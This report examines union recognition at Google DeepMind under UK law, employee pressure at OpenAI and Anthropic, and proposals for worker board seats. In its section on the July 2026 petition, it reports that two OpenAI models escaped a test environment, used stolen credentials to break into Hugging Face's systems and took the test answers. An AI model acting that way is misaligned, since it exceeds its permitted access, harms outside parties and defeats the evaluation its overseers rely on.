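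3. The union applies to the CAC, which decides whether to accept the case. The union must be independent of the employer, the employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10 percent of the proposed bargaining unit must be union members, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains.
4. The two sides try to agree on who belongs in the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the CAC decides.
5. The workers in the unit vote. If most of them are already union members, the CAC can usually grant recognition without a ballot.
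6. If the union wins, the two sides negotiate over how they will bargain. If they cannot agree, the CAC imposes a procedure.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made two of these steps easier from April 6, 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. A union no longer has to show in advance that most of the unit would probably support it, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). It also needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas previously the votes in favor also had to come from at least 40 percent of the workers in the unit.

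The second change could decide the result at DeepMind. In a unit of 1,200 people, a union used to need at least 480 votes regardless of turnout. Organizers now hope that just over half the office will vote and that most of those voters will support the union. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, the union would win with the support of about a quarter of the unit, whereas under the old rule it would have fallen 179 votes short of the threshold.

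A win on a low turnout would be valid, but it might not worry management much. A union's bargaining strength depends mainly on how many people would act together if talks broke down, and a low turnout would suggest that most of the office would not. If the union lost, it would generally have to wait three years before applying again for the same workers.

The law also restricts what each side may do to influence the vote. According to *Trade unions*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, ordinary management decisions, such as an unrelated disciplinary case, do not normally count as unfair practices unless the employer intends them to affect the recognition process. The organizers say DeepMind's managers at first argued that unions were undemocratic but have since been reluctant to oppose the campaign too forcefully.

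### The ballot date and the size of the unit

No order for a ballot had been reported by the start of December. WIRED's account of the application gave no date for a decision, and the organizers told colleagues to expect a vote in the coming months. On December 1, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) called the election "upcoming" but gave no date.

Two other cases from 2026 give a rough idea of the timing. In a dispute over security and reception staff, the CAC took about four weeks to accept the application, according to its *Acceptance Decision* (2026). In a case about workers who maintain communications equipment for London's transport network, the committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) came 12 weeks after the application, even though the two sides agreed on the bargaining unit. At that pace, the DeepMind case would reach the same stage in early February 2027, before any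 ballot.

Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. Nolan gives about 1,000 staff tied to the London office, Computer Weekly "at least 1,000", the CWU "over 1,000" and Steinhorn 1,200. Most of these figures are compatible, since 1,200 is more than 1,000. WIRED describes the unit as roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. If that description is exact, some of the lab's researchers may fall outside the unit, in which case the union would not negotiate for them.

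The official number will depend on the fourth step. The CWU's technology branch recently reached the same step with British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. The union and the foundation could not agree on whether to include managers in the bargaining unit, so the question went to a CAC hearing in October, as Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes.

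The boundary of the bargaining unit can affect who wins. In a unit of 1,000 people, the unions need 100 members to meet the 10 percent requirement. Google has about 7,000 staff in Britain, so a unit covering all of them would require 700 members, many from teams with no particular interest in DeepMind's military work. The new Act lets the government set the requirement between 2 and 10 percent, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Trade unions*, so the unions may eventually need fewer members.

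A different union may soon try to recruit those 7,000 employees. In early November Google signed an agreement that lets Prospect, which represents many scientists and engineers, hold sessions and recruit at its British offices. Staff will be able to discuss pay, flexible working and the use of AI, according to Good News For The UK's *Google UK signs agreement allowing Prospect union to access workplaces* (2026). The agreement followed a new legal right of access. Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that an employer has 15 working days to answer a union's request and the two sides then have 25 to negotiate, after which the union can take the matter to the CAC. Having access does not oblige Google to negotiate with Prospect about anything else.

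### What a ballot win would compel

If the CAC has to impose a bargaining procedure, the procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to meet the union, consider its claims on those subjects and reply, but it would not have to agree to any of them. American law requires bargaining over more subjects than these three.

According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that they may negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This is broadly what the law would require after a contested ballot, except that the law also covers ordinary pay. The unions know this, since their earlier *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked employees to support bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, and the campaign's list of common questions included whether those three subjects were "too limiting".

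| What staff want | What Google would have to do after a ballot win | How else staff might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Negotiate, but not agree | Voluntary agreement or a strike |
| An end to military use of Google's AI | Nothing | Voluntary agreement, publicity or resignations |
| The return of the weapons pledge | Nothing | Google could restore it alone, and remove it again |
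| An independent ethics body | Nothing | Voluntary agreement on its members and powers |
| A right to refuse projects on moral grounds | Nothing, except negotiate over related pay | A clause in employment contracts |

The last row shows a possible way around the limit. A recognized union could not make Google discuss whether a researcher may refuse to adapt a model for a military customer, but it could ask for a rule that anyone who moves to other work keeps the same salary and bonus. American dock and film unions got around a similar limit this way. Google could still reject the proposal, and would probably argue that it was really about choosing projects.

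A recognized union also has a legal right to information, but only what it needs to bargain on the subjects it is recognized for. That would include salary data but almost certainly not the terms of a Pentagon contract. The law also lets an employer withhold information if disclosing it would harm national security. Recognition would therefore do little to help staff learn how the military uses Gemini.

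A win would still bring some practical benefits. Employers have to consult recognized unions about redundancies, safety at work and transfers of staff to another company. Unite's guide *Yes to Unite at Google* adds that a union can "raise other issues of collective interest to employees". A representative chosen by the staff could bring up the Pentagon at every meeting, and managers would have to respond each time, even if only to say that it was not on the agenda.

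### What Google could agree to

None of these limits applies if Google chooses to discuss more. The government's guide *Joining a trade union* says that under a voluntary arrangement, the employer and the union decide what they will discuss. They can also add subjects after a ballot. Google could lawfully give a staff committee a veto over every military contract, though nothing it has done so far suggests that it would.

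British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally enforceable unless it says in writing that it is. Without that wording, a promise about weapons might last no longer than the one Google removed from its website. A right to refuse projects would be stronger if it became part of each person's employment contract, because an employee could then go to court over it.

The ethics body is the demand that comes closest to real oversight, but the campaign has not publicly explained who would appoint its members, whether it could stop a contract or only comment on one, or what it would be allowed to see. Access would be especially difficult under the Pentagon deal. Gemini runs there on classified networks, so members without security clearance might never learn how the military used it. Google may also see much less than it would with an ordinary customer. The body would have its best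 chance to act before Google signed a contract, when it could still object to a phrase like "any lawful purpose".

The right to refuse has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model like Gemini. It worked reasonably well in principle when a military contract meant a separate project, as Maven did. But the version of Gemini that writes office emails may be closely related to the one on a military network, and a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer. One DeepMind employee told Computer Weekly that even purely administrative uses helped Israel's military work faster and more cheaply. An employee who consistently took that view would have to refuse most work on Gemini, not just one project.

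Even a narrower refusal would leave the decision with management, who could give the work to somebody else. But it would protect the employee's conscience and could slow a project that depended on a few specialists.

One researcher was more ambitious, telling Nolan that staff might win a role in the lab's ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Any of these would resemble codetermination, but British law would not require Google to grant them.

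### Research strikes

The organizers have also raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything they expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Such a strike could be hard for managers to counter. It would be less visible than a dockworkers' walkout, because research often produces nothing for weeks anyway, and managers can't order people to have good ideas.

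The employees have some leverage. Steinhorn reports that the lab worries a lot about people leaving and has had no layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the campaign, argues that models need continuous maintenance and that the labs "cannot afford strikes". But DeepMind has about a dozen other offices in North America and Europe, and Google could move some of the work there. Liguori also said the staff were not close to a strike.

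British law makes a strike over military contracts risky. Unions have legal protection only when a dispute with the employer is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions, discipline or how work is allocated. A strike purely to cancel the Pentagon agreement could fall outside that definition, and Google could then ask a court to stop it. The union would have a stronger legal position if it struck for a contractual right to refuse military work, because that demand concerns its members' own jobs.

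The union would also have to hold a formal strike ballot and give notice. Employees who just agreed among themselves to work less hard on Gemini would be breaking their contracts without the protection of a lawful strike. Dismissing someone for taking part in a lawful strike used to be automatically unfair only during the first 12 weeks, but the new Act removes that limit, according to Irwin Mitchell.

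A union does not need recognition to call a lawful strike. The ballot at DeepMind could still make the threat of a strike more credible by showing both sides how many people support the union. But if only 200 people voted yes, Google would have good reason to doubt that a research strike would hold.

The 2018 protest worked in roughly this way, through pressure rather than a legal right. One researcher told Nolan that employees had succeeded by making controversial projects too damaging to continue. Whether that approach works depends on how much a contract is worth to the company, and Google would now have to weigh its staff's anger against the risk of being treated as Anthropic was.

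### Liguori's resignation and the right to speak

Liguori, a theoretical physicist by training, resigned because she believed that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human control over automated systems that can kill people within seconds. She also made public the lab's employment agreement for researchers, which included a non-disparagement clause that barred them for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. She checked for similar clauses at other frontier labs and found none as restrictive.

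British law already overrides contract terms that would stop workers from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. That protection is strongest for reports to the employer or a regulator, and it does not cover every criticism. A former researcher who thought the lab was testing a model too hastily, but had no evidence of a danger or a broken law, might reasonably stay silent.

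In early November current employees took up the issue. They objected to terms that could silence them even after they left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* ("Google is developing powerful AI. Workers demand the right to warn", 2026). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* similarly reports that researchers want to speak openly about the risks of AI in general.

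The company is now looking to change the clauses, including those in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn. If it does, one resignation and the publicity around it will have led to a change that a recognized union could not have forced Google to discuss. Seven months of formal requests and talks had not yet produced any agreement. The comparison is a little unfair to the union, because Liguori had been part of its campaign and the organizing may have made Google more anxious to avoid another dispute. Google would also lose much less by rewriting a clause than by giving up a military customer.

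This may turn out to be the campaign's most useful result for oversight. Volkswagen's engineers had no safe way to tell a worker director about the emissions software, and a lifelong ban on criticism would discourage people at an AI lab in much the same way. But freedom to speak helps outsiders only after an employee has seen a problem and decided to risk describing it, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release.

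### Military use and dangerous capabilities

The DeepMind campaign is strong on motive, which was the weak point in several earlier cases. Its supporters are trying to influence a decision that most worker representatives have left to management. They are not mainly trying to protect their pay or jobs, and some are willing to make their employer less profitable.

The campaign's formal demands mostly concern who uses Google's AI and for what purpose. They do not include a say over when to start or stop a training run, how the lab uses its own models internally, or what should happen if a model fails its safety tests. An independent ethics body might take up those questions if its terms were broad enough, and the organizers did ask for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed" in their November email. But a committee set up to review military contracts might have no right to see the results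 of tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biology.

The two concerns overlap only in some cases. A model that chooses targets without proper human control is dangerous partly because the military is using it and partly because it may make mistakes. But Google could cancel every military contract and still release a model that helped criminals break into hospitals, and the demands published in May would give staff no way to prevent it.

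One current employee suggested to Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI threatening humanity's existence than about military contracts, and that this could inspire a separate union movement. The DeepMind organizers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy their method. Those employees could seek recognition through the same six steps, but their employers would only have to discuss pay, hours and holidays. The employers could decline to discuss a demand for a veto over dangerous models, just as they could decline to discuss a demand to end work with the Pentagon.

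## Staff pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly tried to influence their companies without a union, through petitions, resignations and public criticism. Their most powerful action came in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff overturned the board's removal of the chief executive in less than a week. Staff who have since pressed for more caution have won much less.

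### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. It could dismiss a chief executive without shareholder approval, a power many people would want an AI lab's overseers to have.

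Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

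The staff had no legal right to overrule the board, but the directors could not have replaced nearly the whole workforce. If they had kept Altman out, they could still have lost the company, because almost nobody would have been left to run its systems or build the next model. Mass threats to quit often fail because each person has to find another job, but according to the letter, Microsoft had offered everyone a job. Microsoft also already had access to much of OpenAI's technology. Investors were also pressing the board for Altman's return.

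### Why the staff signed

Money was one likely reason. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and some stood to make millions. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

Loyalty to Altman was another reason to sign, since many employees admired him. Some people may have signed mainly to avoid standing out, because a missing name is easy to notice once most of an office has signed.

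The directors also gave the staff almost no details of what Altman had done. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and directors whom many of them had never met. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. One of the directors, Helen Toner, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees might have been more sympathetic to the board if they had heard that in November 2023.

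The share sale probably explains much of the speed and breadth of the revolt, since almost everyone who owned shares had the same financial interest. But the letter doesn't show why people signed it, and they could also have done so out of devotion to Altman or anger about the lack of an explanation. Knowing whether employees with no shares to sell signed less often would help separate these motives.

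The missing explanation may matter most for oversight, because the board could have provided one. A safety board that stops a profitable release for reasons it cannot share with staff could face the same revolt. Employees would then be overruling the board and siding with the executive it had tried to restrain.

### A petition that executives signed

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately slow that progress. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

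The signers could see from their own work how quickly AI was taking over research. They also knew that two OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing. This weakens the argument that a lab's staff see dangers first.

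The petition put little pressure on management, since some managers had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed the request. Support among the rest of the staff was harder to judge. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi relays a count that compares the number of signers with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

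| Letter | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 | About 770 | More than 90% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind, July 2026 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 2026 percentages are rough and probably understate how many people agreed, because signatures were counted within a day of publication and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Even so, only about one in 30 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition about the danger of the technology, whereas nearly all of them signed within days in 2023, when their chief executive's job and their own equity were at stake. Signing the 2026 petition also required much less of them.

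The mild wording helped attract signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi agreed that it was too soft for the situation, but argued that stronger language would have lost important names. Organizers at a single lab would face the same tradeoff, since a demand to stop a particular training run would attract fewer signatures than a request to prepare for the possibility of stopping one.

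Both companies later paused some training while they investigated what their models had done, partly in response to the growing alarm, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). It is hard to say how much the petition contributed, because the break-in alone gave them reason to pause. The pauses did not last long. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, a month after the petition, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

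### The donation Brockman dropped

OpenAI's staff had a clearer success in a dispute over political donations. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, and some of the company's researchers openly criticized the group. By the end of September 2026, he had dropped the plan. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages, starting in June, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer showed employees a draft post about the company's views on AI policy.

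The researchers did not need secret test results for this campaign, because they knew the group's positions and could judge the donation as well as Brockman could. The company could also grant their request without delaying a product or turning away a customer.

Employees also say they helped change OpenAI's position on regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson instead attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Public hostility to AI was also growing, and executives who expected some regulation had their own reasons to help write it. Staff probably influenced the donation more than the company's views on regulation, since they had criticized the political group directly.

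Both results could still matter for oversight. An audit law backed by OpenAI would also apply to its rivals and would remain in force after the employees who argued for it left. Curi adds that researchers at Anthropic complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, so their influence extended to the company's choice of customers.

### One resignation and three dismissals

On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build the technology before someone less careful did.

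Coxon objected to the direction of both companies but revealed no hidden test result or broken rule. He asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" or to consider whether they should go on working. Two senior colleagues supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

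*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the resignation drew public attention to AI safety. It is much harder to identify anything Anthropic did differently because of it. Coxon could no longer see the company's plans or argue about them in meetings, and a company can usually replace one person. His colleagues' support may be more useful, since they could still object to the next decision and had shown that they could criticize their employer in public.

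On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company first said that they had broken its protocols for confidential material, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared information with an outside AI safety organization. They had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), so they probably knew much more about it than most of their colleagues.

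A week later the three published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they sent it to OpenAI's safety committees and warned that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with its decision to fire them.

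An outsider cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what permissions they had. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of that secret, because a careless disclosure about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Whoever is right, cautious colleagues will stop talking to outside experts if they cannot tell which conversations are allowed.

OpenAI had given way on a donation and then dismissed three people within about a day. It seems to tolerate open argument about its politics much better than any loss of control over information, and oversight of a model depends mainly on information.

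### Organizing across companies

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, argued that AI company employees should unionize. Lab managers can answer almost any demand for caution by saying that a rival will build the same model anyway. *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?* (Steinhorn 2026) summarizes Alexander's argument that the threat of a competitor would carry less weight if staff at several labs organized and refused the same work together.

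Suppose three labs are each about to train a model that they can't yet control. If only one lab's staff refuse to work on it, that lab falls three months behind, its employees' shares lose value, and the public is hardly safer. If the staff of all three refuse, training is delayed by three months everywhere and no lab falls behind the others. An employee who thinks the first refusal is pointless might well support the second. American dock and film employers accept industry-wide contracts for much the same reason, since the terms also bind their competitors.

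The July petition is some evidence that such coordination could work. Employees of four competitors signed the same text, which named competition as the main obstacle to slowing down. But very few people from xAI seem to have signed, and no Chinese lab took part. A boycott by the most cautious labs' employees could put the least cautious lab ahead. Staff would also have to trust that their counterparts at other labs had stopped, which is hard to check from outside.

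Steinhorn suggests that researchers could make a more modest demand and ask their employers for verified disclosures of how the labs divide their computing power among different uses. The idea comes from the forecaster Eli Lifland. Such a right would only provide information, but it would let staff at one lab see whether another had kept its promise to slow down. A lab might also accept it more readily than a veto.

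Antitrust law may also favor unions over labs in coordinating a slowdown. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, noted that such coordination raises antitrust problems, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. American law largely exempts unions that act alone in their members' interests. The exemption would be doubtful if unions and labs agreed to keep products off the market, and nobody has tested it on AI.

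### Shares and the price of refusing

Lab employees receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares. A commenter on the forum post *what if ai safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large proportion of lab staff giving up unvested stock. Another participant pointed out that people who resign also give up their bargaining power.

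An engineer with $4 million in shares, half of them unvested, would lose $2 million by resigning in protest. If a union instead delayed a release and the company lost a tenth of its value as a result, the engineer would lose $400,000 and keep the job. Joint action would therefore cost the engineer much less than resignation, but $400,000 is still a lot to give up for other people's safety.

Share prices matter more as the companies prepare to go public. By September, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, and OpenAI for more than $1 trillion. Employees who expect to become rich within months have a strong reason to avoid a public fight.

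Wealth can also make people more independent. OpenAI has let employees sell up to $30 million in stock before its listing, according to thezvi. An employee who has sold that much can afford to lose the job and no longer needs the next model to succeed. A lab that wanted honest advice from a staff committee might therefore prefer members who had already sold their shares.

Owning shares doesn't give staff much control. Anthropic's new governance structure gives its seven founders a joint block of 50.1 percent of the votes, so employees could not outvote them even by voting together. Shares also gave OpenAI a way to keep departing employees quiet. Until May 2024, its exit papers let it cancel even their vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them and staff objected.

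Employees' equity is a serious objection to relying on them for oversight, but it discourages resigning more than organizing. Coxon and several researchers before him resigned anyway, but they were a small minority, and a union would need the support of most of their colleagues.

### Whether enough people care

Ordinary employees may not worry about safety more than their managers do, a doubt raised in a reply to the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* If Marks is right that concern increases with seniority, giving the whole staff a vote could make a lab less cautious. The evidence is thin, though, and senior employees have less to fear from speaking publicly, so it is easy to overestimate how much more worried they are.

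The most worried employees may also leave, or gather at a single company. A comment on *Unions for AI safety?* points out that when they move to a lab with a better reputation for safety, fewer remain at the other labs, where a union would need them most. The petition fits this pattern, since the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. But Anthropic's chief executive had signed it, which made signing safer there.

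The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The customers or members who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organization, which then loses the people most likely to complain. A company can speed up this loss. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), about an earlier group of OpenAI critics, describes a familiar sequence in which idealistic employees speak out and the company eliminates their team in a reorganization. The comment on unions adds that recruiters could start screening out applicants who seem likely to slow the company down.

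Instead of resigning, staff can stay and refuse some work. A participant in the discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guessed that a lab would usually not fire a safety researcher who refused to help make models more powerful, because it would not want to create a martyr. The researcher would more likely lose influence and feel uncomfortable at work. Another participant thought loud resignations like Coxon's had more effect. Both could be right, since a resignation reaches the public, while someone who stays can still learn what the company plans.

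### A few researchers with a lot of power

The employees who have influenced OpenAI and Anthropic differ from most workers. According to Curi, the best AI researchers are so scarce that companies competed for them in 2025 with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers.

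Researchers can use this leverage without an election or a union, but they hold it as individuals. A recruiter, a cleaner or a contractor who rates model outputs can see something alarming and have no way to make executives listen. Researchers also have no duty to consult anyone. If ten of them want a training run to stop and ten others want it to continue, the outcome may depend on which group the company is more afraid of losing.

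Some officials in Washington told Curi that the companies keep changing their positions on regulation, and a source close to the administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. That complaint partly reflects a preference for OpenAI's earlier views, but it is also fair to ask why a few highly paid scientists should have so much influence over national policy. An elected committee could better justify having that influence, although it would still represent only the lab's own employees.

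Most technology workers had enormous leverage over their employers only a few years ago, but it has eroded, especially because of AI, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Staff at the frontier labs are an exception, at least for now.

### How long the leverage could last

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. A strike by programmers would therefore stop less of the company's work than it would have in 2023. Managers could keep the coding agents running and ask a few colleagues to supervise them.

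But AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. If AI completes nine of a project's ten steps and only a person can do the tenth, such as deciding which result to trust, the project can't be finished without that person, who may become more valuable because the other steps now go so quickly. The labs have also kept hiring. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and LinkedIn listed more than 10,000 in July 2026.

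Growth makes organizing harder. A repeat of the 2023 letter with the same level of support would now need more than 9,000 signatures, from people who mostly don't know one another. As AI takes over more steps in the research, the number of people whose absence could stop a project may fall from thousands to perhaps a few dozen. That small group would then hold the leverage, and management could reward or replace its members individually, well before AI could do the research alone.

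Nobody knows how long this will take. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly, plausible within two years. Recognition campaigns and first contracts can easily take that long. If staff want lasting rights, they have good reason to bargain for them while the labs still depend on their work. A binding agreement could protect those rights until it expired, even if staff lost their leverage, but they would need leverage again to renew it.

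### Acting together under American law

Most American employers can dismiss employees for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The National Labor Relations Act forbids dismissing employees for "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. To be protected, usually at least two employees must act together, or one must act on behalf of others.

In 1959 seven workers walked out of a Baltimore machine shop because the furnace had broken and the shop was bitterly cold, and their employer fired them. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that the National Labor Relations Act protected them, although they had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving. Lab engineers who walked out together over exhausting hours would have similar protection.

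The National Labor Relations Act protects workers much less securely when their concern is about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station for disloyalty. During a dispute with their employer, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programs without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nurses who had reported excessive heat at a nursing home, because it found that they had acted out of concern for the residents and not for their own working conditions.

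The nurses' case is a bad sign for AI researchers who want to protect the public. *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) recounts that the Google employees who signed the April 2026 letter about the Pentagon wanted the company to reject all classified work. A court could decide that this demand concerned Google's customers and was too weakly connected to the employees' own jobs. Collective bargaining has the same limit, since an employer may refuse to discuss many decisions about products.

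Employees who oppose a model's release would have a better chance of protection if their petition connected that demand to working conditions. For example, it could demand that the company not discipline staff for reporting failed tests, or complain that an internal agent can read staff messages or that a launch date requires unsafe hours. The Act would still generally not cover someone who passed on genuine trade secrets, so it may not help the three researchers much if OpenAI's account is accurate. California separately bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which could help employees who petition the government.

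The remedies are also slow. A contested case may last for years, and a lab would probably have released several new models before it had to take anyone back. The Board can order a company to reinstate people with back pay, but it cannot impose a fine.

### Employees who count as managers

The Act does not protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. Team leaders such as Hubinger and Marks may well be supervisors, so Anthropic could perhaps have dismissed them for supporting Coxon without violating the Act. If concern does increase with seniority, the law gives the least protection to the people most likely to object.

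The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make or carry out their employer's policies. The leading case, *NLRB v. Yeshiva University*, concerned professors at a private university in New York who had voted for a union. They had no staff to supervise, but together they largely decided what the university taught, how it graded students and whom it admitted. In 1980 the Court ruled 5–4 that this made them managers, so the university did not have to bargain with them.

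Under the ruling, the more power an employee committee has over AI, the more easily its members could lose the Act's protection. A researcher who runs safety tests and reports the results is probably a professional employee, whom the Act protects. But if the lab puts that researcher on a committee whose advice on releases it nearly always follows, it can argue that the researcher now makes company policy and is therefore no longer protected.

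Under a 2014 Board ruling, a lab would have to show that its employees really control important decisions, so a committee that management often ignores should not count. But the present Board may be less sympathetic to employees. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* reports that the Board has regained the quorum it needs to decide cases and could reconsider several precedents. Student workers at Stanford dropped their union petition because a ruling against them might have ended bargaining rights for students at other private universities. Lab employees who brought the first case about a safety committee would take a similar risk for everyone in the industry.

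### Reporting a danger

Whistleblower laws protect employees even when they act alone, but most cover only reports of illegal conduct. Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that in 2024 a group of current and former lab employees objected that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked for anonymous channels to company boards and regulators. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap by protecting employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not cover most other staff, and it gives no general protection for going to a journalist or an outside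 safety organization.

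## Designing worker representation for a frontier AI lab

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have influenced their companies mainly when executives feared that employees would leave. A right to board seats or an elected council would not depend on that fear. Several proposals would create such rights, but most concern large companies in general and only partly fit an AI lab.

### What the proposals would give workers

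U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the *Accountable Capitalism Act* in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The bill would have required every company with more than $1 billion in annual receipts to obtain a federal charter and let workers elect at least two fifths of its directors. A company that failed to do so for 180 days would have owed $50,000 to $100,000 a day and risked losing its charter.

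The bill would also have required directors to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of everyone the company materially affects. A worker director could therefore have voted against a release to protect the public, without having to show that this benefited the company's staff. But the duty didn't rank any interest above the others, and only the company or its larger shareholders could have sued to enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are already public benefit corporations, whose directors have a similar duty, so the worker seats would have been the bigger change for them.

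The U.S. House of Representatives' *Reward Work Act* (2026) would have employees elect at least a third of the directors of every company listed on an American stock exchange, with one vote each, according to *Reward Work Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA. The bill went to a House committee in April and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. It would cover Google's parent, Alphabet, and Anthropic after its stock market debut (The Irish Times, 2026, *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but said it might wait, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The bill would not apply to OpenAI while it stayed private, whereas Warren's would have.

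The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which Senator Bernie Sanders commissioned, recommends that workers elect at least 45 percent of the directors of large corporations. This is meant to give them a say in how AI "is used in their companies", so the proposal is mostly about firms that use AI. The staff also want large corporations to give workers at least 20 percent of their stock, which at a lab would give employees another reason to favor profitable releases.

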